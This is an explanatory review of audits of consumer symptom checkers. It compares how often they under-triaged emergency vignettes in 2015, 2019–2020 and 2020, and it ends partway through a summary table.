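# Under-triage by consumer symptom checkers: what the audit studies found about emergency cases

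## What is a symptom checker, and what counts as under-triage?

A symptom checker is a website or app that takes a person's symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. It is meant for people without medical training, who have usually not yet spoken to a doctor or nurse and mostly need to decide whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment, or stay at home. Triage is the sorting of cases by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it in emergency departments and on telephone helplines. A symptom checker does it without a physical examination and often without the patient's medical history, and Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* that some errors are inevitable.

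The most serious error is a missed emergency, such as when a person having a heart attack reads that a doctor's appointment next week is soon enough. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens since 2015, when Semigran, Linder and colleagues tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 written cases in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*.

Many people use these tools, though data on how many are patchy. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports that about 13% of German adults had consulted an app for self-diagnosis. In *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a review of 27 studies, Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019) found that younger and more educated people use these online services more, while older and less educated patients tend to prefer the telephone or a face-to-face visit.

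Health services have adopted symptom checkers too. England's National Health Service (NHS) runs NHS 111, a helpline for problems that are urgent but not emergencies, and launched an online version in late 2017 (Turnbull, MacLellan and colleagues, 2023, *A multimethod study of NHS 111 online*). People completed about 7.8 million triages there in 2024/25. NHS Pathways (2026), the NHS service which supplies the questions, counted 738,406 in April 2026. In July 2026 the British government announced that it would add AI triage to the NHS App, for 200,000 patients in the first year and for all users by April 2028 (Stan, 2026, *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*). From 2019 to 2023 Rwanda's national service, babyl, used AI to help triage patients in almost 3.9 million consultations (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in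 primary care*).

### From the first question to the advice

NHS 111 online, for example, starts with a page called *Check your symptoms*, which lists the possible advice, from calling 999 (the emergency number) or going to A&E (the hospital emergency department) to looking after yourself at home. The user picks a main symptom from about 120 topics. The service handles one symptom at a time, so someone with a headache and a rash has to choose whichever bothers them more. It then asks a series of questions, and the NHS tells users that the more questions they get, the less serious the problem is likely to be. Finally, it advises the user where to go but does not give a diagnosis.

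The median triage on NHS 111 online took 82 seconds in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *111 online 2024/25* (2025). Of the completed triages, 9% ended in advice to call an ambulance and 11% in advice to go to an emergency treatment centre, a category that includes urgent treatment centres, which provide a lower level of care than a full A&E department. Another 44% ended in advice to contact primary care, such as a general practitioner (GP), and 8% in self-care. Most of the rest concerned repeat prescriptions or dental problems.

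*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy in symptom-based health checkers* describes much the same three steps for commercial tools such as WebMD, Symptomate and Ubie, where users enter symptoms, answer related questions and read the result. The main difference is that the result usually includes a list of possible conditions, often ranked by likelihood. Tools may also express the likelihood in everyday terms. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* gives the example that 7 out of 10 people with the same symptoms turned out to have a certain condition.

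### How the tools reach their advice

The simplest tools are lists of advice sorted by complaint. The user chooses "back pain" and gets a page about it, perhaps with a few warning signs that call for a doctor, but has to do the triage themselves. Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016), in *Sorting out symptoms*, compared online information of this sort to a leaflet at the local surgery and objected that it gives no specific advice on what to do next. They worked for Babylon, a London company with a competing product, but the objection is fair.

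A second design is the fixed decision tree, where each answer determines the next question. NHS 111 online uses the same system as the telephone service, and NHS Pathways' *How it works* explains the order of questions for the telephone version. Life-threatening matters come first: consciousness, breathing, choking, fits, and serious conditions that callers name themselves, such as a heart attack or stroke. A sufficiently serious answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questions, so a long run of questions is reassuring. If no answer is that serious, the call moves to a body map, then to questions about the main symptom, and ends with a level of care and a time frame, not a diagnosis.

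Babylon's 2016 app, babylon check, combined a decision tree with a points system. Middleton and colleagues treated triage as two separate problems. Emergencies have well-established "red flags", which may be single symptoms (a seizure) or combinations (chest pain with shortness of breath). Telling a GP case from a self-care case is more a matter of judgement. The app therefore linked red flags directly to an outcome such as "hospital", and triggered that outcome only if the user selected every symptom in the combination. Other answers raised or lowered a score, and a high enough score could also trigger an outcome. At the end, the app discarded any outcomes that a more serious answer had ruled out and displayed the most urgent one left.

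The third design starts from diseases. The program holds a table of conditions, with an estimate of how common each one is and how often it produces each symptom, and combines the two by Bayes' rule:

P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptoms | disease)

A condition ranks high if it is common, fits the symptoms well, or both. Babylon's later system worked this way, as Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*. In the preprint, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, they explain that epidemiological data, where available, provided the estimates of how common a disease is, and several independent medical experts provided the symptom estimates. The program then picks the follow-up questions that would do most to confirm or rule out the disease under consideration.

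Ranking possible causes by likelihood is not enough to decide how urgently to act. For some chest pain, indigestion may be much more likely than a heart attack, but going to hospital may still be the right advice. Baker and colleagues therefore added a utility model, a standard way of weighing the possible consequences of each choice by their probability, so that a small chance of something lethal can outweigh a large chance of something trivial.

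A decision tree can miss an emergency when the patient starts from the wrong symptom or answers "none of these" to the question that would have flagged it. A disease-ranking program can miss one when its tables understate how likely or how serious the dangerous condition is. Medical chatbots, which are built on large language models, have no explicit tree or table to inspect.

### Right answers and wrong ones

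Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than it needs. In the audits, a small group of doctors usually decides how urgent each case is, and their decision is called the reference answer. Most audits use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients that serve as test cases. A vignette audit enters the same vignettes into several tools and scores their advice. The person who types in each vignette and answers the tool's questions is called the inputter. The under-triage rate from such a study is how often a tool's advice was less urgent than the reference answer, and it doesn't measure effects on patients.

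Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, recommend three urgency levels: emergency (call the emergency number or go straight to an emergency department), non-emergency (see a primary care doctor) and self-care (treat the problem at home, or wait and see). Under-triage can happen between either pair of adjacent levels. A symptom checker under-triages if it tells someone who needs a primary care doctor to stay at home, or tells someone having a heart attack to see a primary care doctor. The second mistake is much more dangerous.

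The boundaries between triage levels vary from study to study. Kopka and Feufel point out that it is unclear whether an urgent care clinic counts as emergency care, which determines whether a tool that sends a user with suspected appendicitis to one has made an error. Middleton and colleagues add that the correct triage level may depend on the country's health system. Some researchers also count only certain errors as under-triage. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm, and suspect that this partly explains its low under-triage rate.

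### Two tools with the same score

Audits most often report triage accuracy, the share of all cases, at every urgency level, that are assigned the correct level. This figure is easy to understand, but it can be very misleading about emergencies because it combines them with less urgent cases.

Suppose an audit uses 45 vignettes: 15 emergencies, 15 cases for a GP and 15 for self-care. Tool A gets all the emergencies right but over-triages 15 other cases, sending 10 GP cases to hospital and telling 5 self-care patients to see a GP. Tool B under-triages 15 cases. It tells 9 emergency patients to see a GP or stay at home, and tells 6 GP patients to stay at home. Each tool gets the other 30 cases right, so each has a triage accuracy of 67%.

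Two other measures separate them. Sensitivity for emergencies is the share of true emergencies that a tool sends to emergency care. Specificity for emergencies is the share of non-emergencies that it does not send there. Tool C in the table is a program that sends everyone to hospital.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, 15 emergencies | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct advice, 30 other cases | 15 | 24 | 0 |
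| Other cases sent to emergency care | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Triage accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Sensitivity for emergencies | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Specificity for emergencies | 67% | 100% | 0% |

Tool C shows why sensitivity is not enough on its own. It never misses an emergency, but it is useless because it gives the same advice for a stroke and a cold. Middleton and colleagues report that one of the systems in the 2015 audit always advised emergency care. Emergencies made up a third of the cases, so a tool that always answered "hospital" would score 33%, which was the lowest score Semigran and colleagues recorded for any tool.

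Triage accuracy is even more misleading with a more realistic mix of cases, because emergencies make up well under a third of what the public brings to these tools. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have an emergency, the rest divide evenly between GP and self-care cases, and each tool performs at the same rates as before. Tool A now triages 525 cases correctly (50 emergencies and 475 others), or about 53%. Tool B triages 780 correctly (20 emergencies and 760 others), or 78%. Tool B looks far better on this measure, but it has missed 30 of the 50 emergencies. Tool A has missed none, but it has sent about 367 people to hospital when only 50 needed to go. A health service should want neither tool, and triage accuracy alone doesn't show what is wrong with either.

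### What each error costs

Under-triage delays treatment, so the patient's condition may worsen, and someone with a life-threatening illness may die when earlier care would have saved them. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, mention allegations that Babylon's tool had misread heart attacks as panic attacks. The symptoms overlap, so a patient could believe the reassurance and put off emergency care for a heart attack.

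Over-triage can harm users, who may go through unnecessary and occasionally harmful tests, but it also affects other patients. Wallace and colleagues emphasize the harm to people who really need emergency care and wait longer because others are in the queue. British emergency departments already receive more than 23 million visits a year, and *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* estimates that other services could better handle 11.7% of them, or about 2.7 million. Even if NHS 111 online wrongly sent only one user in a hundred to hospital, that would be about 78,000 people a year.

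Chambers and colleagues report that in pilots NHS England ran in 2017, users advised to call 999 or go to an emergency department often said they would ask a GP first. This makes over-triage less harmful, but it also means that people who are correctly told to seek emergency care may not go.

Medicine has no general standard for how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, but it has one for injuries. Nguyen and colleagues cite the American College of Surgeons, which accepts under-triage of about 5% and over-triage of 25–35% for trauma patients. Under-triage by humans is often higher than that. In the studies that Nguyen and colleagues collected, it was 10–19% in primary care, much of it by telephone, and 5–23% in emergency departments. They want symptom checkers to be cautious until better comparisons with existing care are available. Two of the four researchers worked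 for companies that make digital triage tools, Your.MD and eConsult. Middleton and colleagues, at Babylon, instead stressed that a triage system must not be "too risk averse", because needless hospital visits annoy users and burden the health service.

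## How was the 2015 audit done, and what did it find about emergencies?

Before 2015, nobody could say whether symptom checkers as a group tended towards caution or false reassurance, because researchers had mostly tested one tool at a time on the patients of one clinic. Chambers and colleagues describe a test at a student health centre, where 59 people used a program called 24/7 WebMed and then saw a clinician. The program's classification agreed closely with the clinician's diagnosis (a kappa of 0.89–0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Few patients at a student health centre have emergencies, so the result is a poor guide to how the program handles them. Wallace and colleagues list a 2015 study in which 86 patients of a hand clinic entered their symptoms into WebMD and researchers compared its suggestions with a hand surgeon's diagnosis. It covered one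 specialty and did not test whether WebMD judged urgency correctly.

Hannah Semigran and Ateev Mehrotra of Harvard Medical School, with Jeffrey Linder and Courtney Gidengil, gave the same cases to 23 general-purpose symptom checkers and published the results in the BMJ in July 2015. Harvard Medical School's *Harvard researchers tested 23 online symptom checkers* describes the audit as believed to be the first of its kind. Four years later, Chambers and colleagues still considered it the most comprehensive evaluation.

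In a vignette audit, researchers choose the tools, collect the cases, decide the right answer for each case, type every case into every tool, convert the advice to a common scale, and then count how often it matches the right answer. Nearly every step involves a judgement that can change the result.

### Choosing the tools and the cases

Semigran and colleagues searched Apple's App Store and Google Play for phrases such as "symptom checker" and "medical diagnosis". They kept tools that were free, open to the public, in English, and able to give advice on a range of conditions, which ruled out apps for a single specialty. This left 23 very different tools. Symcat drew on national survey data about American doctors' visits, while a tool from the American Academy of Family Physicians displayed a flow chart. The Harvard Medical School Family Health Guide was also available in print.

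Only 15 of the 23 symptom checkers gave triage advice. According to Comstock, in *Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*, 11 offered both a diagnosis and triage, eight offered only a diagnosis, and four offered only triage. The eight without triage included WebMD and the Mayo Clinic, two of the best known. Every figure about emergencies comes from the 15, although the audit paper's abstract gives the range of triage scores "across the 23 individual symptom checkers".

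Semigran and colleagues took the 45 vignettes from existing material, choosing 15 that needed emergency care, 15 that needed a doctor but not urgently, and 15 suitable for self-care. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, a later study that reused some of them, traces them to materials for teaching health professionals and to a medical website with content by a panel of physicians. Healio's *Physicians 'vastly outperform' online symptom checkers in diagnostic accuracy* (2016) counts 26 common conditions and 19 uncommon ones among the 45.

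The full text of the vignettes appears in *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, an appendix that the same group later wrote for a test of ChatGPT. The 15 emergencies are:

- heart attack and stroke
- pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg)
- meningitis, pneumonia, malaria, tetanus and Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks
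- flare-ups of asthma and of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease
- appendicitis, kidney stones and acute liver failure
- haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a dangerous complication of some food poisoning

The emergency cases differ a good deal in how quickly a delay becomes dangerous. A kidney stone is agonizing but seldom fatal within hours, whereas every minute matters in a stroke. The audit scored a missed kidney stone the same as a missed stroke.

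The researchers set the reference answers themselves, and they acknowledge in the appendix that the labels are subjective and that other clinicians may disagree. For example, one vignette describes a 35-year-old man who has had back pain since he shovelled snow three weeks ago and now has a foot drop, meaning that he has trouble lifting the front of one foot. The researchers classed him as a non-emergency, so a tool that sent him to hospital would not be scored as correct, although a doctor worried about lasting nerve damage might well want him seen the same day.

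### One emergency, from the page to the score

In the pulmonary embolism vignette, a 65-year-old man arrives at an emergency department after 30 minutes of breathlessness that began suddenly. He felt faint at first, and the left side of his chest hurts more when he breathes in deeply. He had a hip replacement a week ago and then spent three days in bed, and his left calf is swollen and tender. The vignette also gives his temperature (38.0°C), heart rate (112), blood pressure (95/65) and oxygen saturation (91%).

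A doctor would quickly recognize the signs of a clot in the lung. Surgery and bed rest make leg clots more likely, a clot can travel to the lung, and the patient's low blood pressure and oxygen level suggest that one already has. The reference answers are therefore "pulmonary embolism" for the diagnosis and "emergency care" for triage.

The researchers entered the cases themselves, as HealthExec's *Study finds online symptom sites only correct half the time* reports, so no patients took part. Vignettes are written for clinicians, so whoever enters them has to turn them into something a member of the public could report. In the later ChatGPT version, the man's wife tells the story, and the group says this version followed its earlier practice of adapting the language. She mentions his breathlessness, chest pain, operation, calf and fever, but not his heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level,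 which most people cannot measure at home.

Some of the difficulty remains even after rewording. The person entering the case must choose a main symptom, and a decision tree's later questions depend on that choice. This patient has at least three candidates: breathlessness, chest pain and a swollen calf. Maude (2015), the founder of Isabel, one of the audited tools, objected in a reply to the BMJ that the cases were "very medical". Maude said that over 90% of the cases patients enter into Isabel consist of four to six symptoms in everyday language. Later researchers have studied in detail how much such differences distort an audit.

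Finally the tool gives its advice, and the researchers translate it into one of three levels: emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. This was simple for tools like Drugs.com, which offered exactly three options. For this man, "emergency department" would be correct and "primary care doctor" would be under-triage. Other tools had options that were harder to fit into the three levels, which Semigran and colleagues list.

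| Tool | Number of options | Most urgent option | Least urgent option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs.com | 3 | Emergency department | Home care |
| Healthwise | 4 | Call 911 now | Try home care |
| Steps2Care | 6 | Call 911 now | Self-care at home |
| FreeMD | 7 | Emergency department | Home care |
| EarlyDoc | 4 | Call a doctor now | Complaints don't seem urgent |
| Symptomate | 3 | Emergency room | General practitioner |
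| Isabel | 3 | Emergency services | Family doctor or walk-in care |

EarlyDoc, a Dutch tool, had no option that named an emergency department. If it told the man with the embolism to call a doctor at once, the researchers had to decide whether that was emergency advice. Healthwise had both "seek care now" and "seek care today", so they also had to decide which of its options counted as emergency advice.

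When a tool listed several places to go, the researchers counted the most urgent one, according to I.M. Matters' *Online symptom checkers lacked diagnostic and triage accuracy in simulated cases* (2015). A tool that offered both a family doctor and an emergency room would therefore be scored as correct for the embolism, although the patient might reasonably have chosen the family doctor. The same list would be scored as wrong for someone with a cold. This rule tends to make a tool look better at catching emergencies, and more prone to over-triage, than its users might find it.

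### The results by level of urgency

With 15 tools and 45 vignettes, there could have been 675 triage results. Semigran and colleagues obtained 532. Part of the gap is easy to explain, because one of the tools, Healthy Children, was for parents and most of the patients in the vignettes whose text is quoted above are adults, while another, Doctor Diagnose, gave triage advice only in some cases. The 532 results produced these figures:

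| Correct level of care | Example | Correct advice | 95% confidence interval | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Pulmonary embolism | 80% | 75–86% | Under-triage only |
| Non-emergency | Ear infection | 55% | 47–63% | Either kind |
| Self-care | Viral cold | 33% | 26–40% | Over-triage only |
| All cases | | 57% | 52–61% | Either kind |

The 80% figure is the sensitivity for emergencies, pooled across all the tools. If the 532 results were split about evenly among the three levels, roughly 177 were for emergencies, and about 35 of those gave advice that was not urgent enough.

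The tool that always recommended emergency care raised this figure only slightly. If each of the 15 tools contributed equally, removing that one would lower the pooled sensitivity from 80% to about 79%.

Individual tools had triage accuracies from 33% (interval 19–48%) to 78% (64–91%). According to I.M. Matters, the best performer was the Harvard Medical School Family Health Guide, which came from the researchers' own institution. It was also one of the simplest tools, so a more elaborate program did not guarantee better advice in 2015. The intervals are wide because each tool was tested on at most 45 cases, and 78% is 35 correct answers out of 45. The results are precise enough to distinguish the best tool from the worst, but not to reliably rank those in between.

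The audit is even less informative about how well any single tool handles emergencies, because it included only 15 emergency cases. Each additional miss lowers a tool's sensitivity by almost seven percentage points. If a tool caught 12 of the 15, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%.

The tools were much worse at diagnosis. They listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in the top 20 in only 58%. They did even worse on emergencies. The team later gave the same vignettes to 234 physicians, and AJMC's *Physicians outperform online symptom checkers in diagnosis accuracy* reports that the tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 24.3% of the emergencies, compared with 79.1% for the physicians.

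A program that correctly diagnoses only a quarter of emergencies can still send most of them to hospital, because triage is easier than diagnosis in this respect. For example, it can flag sudden breathlessness with chest pain as dangerous without identifying a blood clot as the cause. Only 11 tools offered both diagnosis and triage, so the two percentages come from partly different sets of tools, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The follow-up did not test whether the physicians would also have been better at triage.

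### Why the authors called the advice risk averse

Semigran and colleagues concluded that the advice was "generally risk averse", meaning that it encouraged people to seek care when self-care would have been reasonable. The evidence is that the tools were too cautious in 67% of the self-care cases, while they were not cautious enough in 20% of the emergencies.

Some of this caution came from the limited advice some tools could give. Isabel, Symcat and Symptomate had no self-care option, so they could not get any of the 15 self-care vignettes right and could score at most 30 out of 45 (67%) overall. These three tools lowered the self-care average, but they don't account for most of the self-care errors. If each tool contributed equally to the average, the other 12 would still have been right about only 41% of the self-care cases.

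In the reply to the BMJ, Maude gave a reason why a company might design a tool that can't recommend self-care. Maude argued that symptom checkers exist to help patients ask their doctors the right questions, not avoid a discussion with a clinician. A tool with that purpose doesn't need to tell anyone to stay at home. But the audit tested the tools as many people use them, to decide whether to see a doctor at all, and a tool that can't recommend self-care is of limited use for that.

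The phrase "risk averse" also covers errors with different consequences, from a needless GP appointment for a cold to a needless trip to hospital. The headline figures combine the two, and they don't include the specificity for emergencies, which would show how many of the milder cases the tools sent to hospital. The researchers were concerned about unnecessary care in general. In KFF Health News' *The App Will See You Now*, they suggest that the tools could prevent some needless visits to the doctor but cause others.

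### What missing one emergency in five means

Symptom checkers can be risk averse on average and still be unsafe for some of the people who need them most. A miss rate of 20% is four times the under-triage rate that the American College of Surgeons accepts for trauma patients. Holding a website to the same limit would be unfair, because injuries differ from illnesses and teams on the scene can examine the patient, but the gap is still large.

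The pooled figure also doesn't show how the misses were distributed across tools. Every tool might have missed three of the 15 emergencies, perhaps the less obvious ones, or a few tools might have missed most of the emergencies while the rest did well. In the second case, switching tools would solve much of the problem for users.

Lincoln Daily News (2015) quotes advice from Wyatt, of the Leeds Institute of Health Sciences, who wrote an editorial on the study. Wyatt advises people with signs of something serious, such as rapid breathing, severe pain or an inability to stand, not to consult a computer: "Don't waste your time surfing, call 911." This is sensible, but it only helps people who already suspect an emergency. The man with the embolism might put his breathlessness down to a week of inactivity after his operation. A symptom checker could help people like him the most if it gets the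 answer right, and harm them the most if it reassures them.

Wyatt thought the tools were better suited to less urgent problems, and recommended those that use the Schmitt or Thompson protocols, which are sets of questions written for nurses triaging patients by telephone. Two of the audited tools, Healthy Children and Steps2Care, used these protocols.

### The comparison with telephone triage

Semigran and colleagues did not think symptom checkers should be judged against a doctor's examination. Comstock reports that they accepted a symptom checker would be a poor replacement for a doctor, but argued that people mostly use one for quick guidance and that the alternative may be a search engine or a nurse-staffed telephone advice line. Semigran told HealthExec that the tools were "pretty good" at directing people with emergencies to care, and about as accurate as the telephone services that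 primary care practices offer.

This comparison is reasonable as a rough guide, but the audit did not test it. No nurse triaged the 45 vignettes, so the tools' 57% is compared with results from other studies, which had different callers and different definitions of a correct answer. The vignettes also included a high share of emergencies, which gave the tools more chances to under-triage than an ordinary advice line has.

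*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a 2020 repeat of the audit, counted 2.82 over-triage errors for every under-triage error in the 2015 results. Since 43% of the 2015 advice was wrong, about 11% of all the advice must have been too relaxed and about 32% too cautious. The 11% is within the 10–19% range that Nguyen and colleagues collected for under-triage by humans in primary care, much of it by telephone. On this rough measure, the 2015 tools under-triaged about as often as the people whose work they might replace. Their main fault was sending too many other people to a doctor.

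## Did later audits find that the tools missed more emergencies?

Kopka and Feufel note that most later studies used the 2015 audit's procedure, and several also reused its vignettes. This makes it possible to compare how well the tools caught emergencies over time. By the end of 2020, three more teams had each tested at least ten general-purpose tools that gave triage advice. All three found that the tools caught a smaller share of emergencies than the 80% in 2015. The lowest share, 57%, came from a repeat of that audit with the same 45 cases.

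### Nineteen tools in Australia

For *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice provided by free online symptom checkers* (2020), Hill, Sim and Mills searched for tools as an Australian patient might. They typed phrases such as "symptom checker" and "cough fever headache" into five search engines and searched the two main app stores. They kept 36 free tools that covered a broad range of conditions, 19 of which gave triage advice.

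The team adapted 30 vignettes from the 2015 audit and added 18 new ones, several about illnesses specific to Australia. Two GPs and an emergency specialist, with 87 years of clinical experience between them, confirmed the reference answers. The team used four levels of urgency instead of the 2015 audit's three, roughly by splitting the middle level in two.

| Level | Typical advice | Vignettes | Correct advice (95% confidence interval) |
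|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Call an ambulance or go to an emergency department | 13 | 63% (52–71%) |
| Urgent | See a GP within 24 hours or go to an urgent care clinic | 14 | 56% (52–75%) |
| Non-urgent | See or call a GP, with no deadline | 11 | 30% (11–39%) |
| Self-care | Stay at home or ask a pharmacist | 10 | 40% (26–49%) |

The tools missed the emergency in 37% of the emergency tests. In about 27%, they told the patient to get care within a day, which was one level too low. In 10%, they recommended non-urgent care or self-care.

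The harm from a one-level miss depends on the illness and on the exact advice, since "urgent" can mean anything from seeing a GP immediately to seeing one within 24 hours. Seeing a GP within four hours probably does little harm to someone with pneumonia, because the GP can send them on to hospital, but the same delay may seriously harm someone having a stroke. Some advice was off by more than one level. The tool Family Doctor recommended non-urgent care for the stroke vignette and self-care for acute liver failure.

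Some tools also struggled to recognize an emergency when given more information. When Hill and colleagues entered the core symptoms of the heart attack vignette (chest pain, sweating and breathlessness) into a tool from the American Association of Retired Persons, it listed no possible causes. When they entered chest pain alone, it listed 51, with heart attack second. The tool prompts users to enter several symptoms, so following its instructions would give the worse result.

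Several of the researchers' choices favoured the tools. They moved deep vein thrombosis from the emergency level to the urgent one, because doctors can now treat it with tablets. They accepted the most urgent advice when a tool gave more than one answer. The person who typed in the cases also knew them well and may have steered the tools towards the right answer. For that reason, *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, a later review by Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues (2023), rated that part of the study at high risk of bias. On the other hand, this person entered only the main complaint and the core symptoms, so a tool that asked about a recent operation, for example, may have got no useful answer.

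Like Semigran and colleagues in 2015, Hill and colleagues called the advice generally risk averse, because the tools recommended urgent or emergency care in 40% of the non-urgent and self-care tests. In an editorial on the study, *Will online symptom checkers improve health care in Australon?*, Dunn (2020) accepted this description but added that unsafe advice for serious conditions mattered "even if such cases are rare", though they were not rare in these tests.

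Gilbert, Wicks and Novorol (2021), an employee, a consultant and a director of the Berlin company Ada Health, also objected to the choice of tools in a letter to the journal. They wrote that the search had missed the company's app, Ada. Australians had downloaded it at least 200 times more often than Symptomate or Symcat, both of which the audit included. Hill and colleagues replied that they had found Ada but had left out tools that required an account, because setting one up takes time that a person with an emergency may not have. Their paper had not mentioned this rule.

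Ada Health then ran its app on the same 48 vignettes. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) report in *Quality of condition suggestions and urgency advice provided by the Ada symptom assessment app* that Ada's advice matched the reference answer in 63% of all cases and in about two-thirds of the 27 emergency and urgent ones. The best tool in the Australian audit, the national service Healthdirect, had scored 61% overall. Although Ada Health paid for the test and its own staff carried it out, the result does not suggest that Hill and colleagues had left out a much safer tool.

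### The same 45 cases, five years later

Some of the drop from 80% to 63% could come from harder cases, because many of the Australian vignettes were new. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* avoids this problem by reusing the 45 vignettes from 2015 and their reference answers. Malte Schmieding and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin only added details that newer apps might ask for, such as when the main complaint began. In early 2020 they found 22 apps that gave triage advice. Between June and December, a research assistant with no clinical training typed the vignettes into the apps, which produced 796 triage results.

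The median app's triage accuracy changed little, from 59.1% in 2015 to 55.8% in 2020, but accuracy on emergencies changed a lot. The table covers only the apps that could recommend self-care, 11 in the first audit and 17 in the second.

| Advice for the emergency vignettes | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care (correct) | 103 (79%) | 116 (57%) |
| Non-emergency care | 22 (17%) | 80 (40%) |
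| Self-care | 5 (4%) | 6 (3%) |
| Total | 130 | 202 |

In 2015 the apps missed 27 of 130 emergencies (21%), and in 2020 they missed 86 of 202 (43%). All of the increase came from emergencies in which an app recommended an ordinary doctor's appointment. The share of emergency patients told to look after themselves did not rise.

Schmieding and colleagues also calculated each app's sensitivity for emergencies, this time including apps that never recommend self-care. The median fell from 85.7% in 2015 to 51.9% in 2020. The spread between apps helps show whether all the tools missed a few emergencies or a few tools missed many, which the pooled 2015 figure could not show. In 2015, the best quarter of apps caught at least 96% of emergencies and the worst quarter caught 67% or fewer, so the choice of app mattered a great deal. It still did in 2020, but both groups did worse, with the best quarter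 catching at least about 78% and the worst quarter 40% or fewer.

Over the same period, the apps sent far fewer cases to emergency care unnecessarily. Median specificity for emergencies rose from 82.1% to 93.3%. Among the apps in the table, the share of non-emergency cases sent to emergency care fell from 32% to 13%, and the share of self-care cases sent there fell from 18% to 3%.

Of the 1,000 users imagined earlier, 50 have an emergency. At the 2015 rates, the apps would miss about 10 of those emergencies and send about 238 of the other 950 users to hospital. At the 2020 rates, they would miss about 21 emergencies and send about 75 of the others to hospital. Staff in an overcrowded emergency department might well prefer the later apps, but users with an emergency would be about twice as likely to be falsely reassured.

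The apps' errors also shifted toward under-triage. The apps made 1.11 over-triage errors for every under-triage error in 2020, down from 2.82 in 2015, and the share of all their advice that was not urgent enough rose from about 10% to about 20%. Schmieding and colleagues write that the apps' errors had come to resemble those of laypeople judging the cases without an app.

The apps had not become noticeably worse at telling emergencies from other cases. The median app correctly judged whether a vignette needed emergency care 78.6% of the time in 2015 and 80% in 2020. The simplest interpretation is that the apps came to require stronger signs of danger before advising emergency care, a change that barely shows in an overall accuracy score.

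Schmieding and colleagues also re-scored the Australian results as a yes-or-no question and found much the same pattern, with a median sensitivity of 61.5% and a median specificity of 95.5%. These figures are compatible with Hill and colleagues' view that the tools were risk averse. The tools were too cautious about mild illness, often telling people with minor complaints to see a doctor within a day, but they seldom told them to go to hospital and were not cautious enough about emergencies.

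### How much of the fall is real?

The two studies mostly tested different products. Schmieding and colleagues could find only eight of the 15 triage tools from 2015 and, unlike Semigran and colleagues, left out apps with fewer than 100,000 downloads or a rating below four stars. Five of the eight tools had improved their overall triage accuracy, and the median rose from 55.9% to 58.3%. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the tools handled emergencies, so the comparison cannot show whether the change happened because older tools had become less cautious or because newer, less cautious ones had replaced them. The distinction would have mattered little to someone choosing an app in 2020.

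One scoring rule also changed. Some tools attach separate advice to each possible diagnosis. In 2015 Semigran and colleagues counted the most urgent advice, while Schmieding and colleagues counted the advice for the diagnosis listed first. The new rule is stricter about emergencies, but it affected only K Health, HealthTap and WebMD. The table above already leaves out K Health and WebMD because they never recommended self-care. Even if HealthTap missed all 15 emergencies under the new rule and would have caught them all under the old one, the apps in the table would still have missed 71 of 202 emergencies (35%) under the old rule.

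A more serious worry is that a single person, who was not a native English speaker, entered every vignette. Schmieding and colleagues call this their study's greatest limitation. They wrote rules in advance for ambiguous situations, such as a question that the vignette did not answer, but someone else might still have chosen different symptoms. One set of entries is not enough to estimate how much that would have changed the results.

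Another possible bias would have favored the 2020 apps. The vignettes had been public for five years, so developers could have tuned their apps to them. The share of emergencies the apps caught still fell.

The pandemic is not the whole explanation either, because Hill and colleagues had submitted their paper by August 2019, before it began. Schmieding and colleagues did test during the pandemic, which might have made companies more reluctant to send people to hospital.

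*Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) is a useful check because it covers tools tested in the same year with nearly the same cases. Between 25 February and 13 March 2020, a researcher without clinical training entered 50 vignettes into 12 tools available in Britain, ten of which gave full triage advice. The team reused 44 vignettes from the 2015 audit, leaving out Rocky Mountain spotted fever because it is not prevalent in Britain or western Europe, and added six, including depression and Covid-19. A second person checked a sample of the entries and agreed with the first in 91.5% of them. The reference answers followed guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.

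These tools gave the right advice in 106 of 149 emergency tests, or 71%. They missed the other 29%, which is worse than in 2015 but clearly better than the 43% missed in the Berlin study. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Ceney and colleagues counted advice to get an appointment or speak to someone within an hour as emergency advice, while a three-level scale could count some of that advice as non-emergency care. The studies also tested different sets of tools, and the triage accuracy of individual tools across all levels of urgency ranged from 35.6% to 90%. The industry-funded study found 112 cases of over-triage and 78 of under-triage, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1, which falls between the ratios in the other two audits.

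| Audit | Time of testing | Triage tools | Emergencies with correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semigran and colleagues | Published 2015 | 15 | 80% |
| Hill and colleagues | By August 2019 | 19 | 63% |
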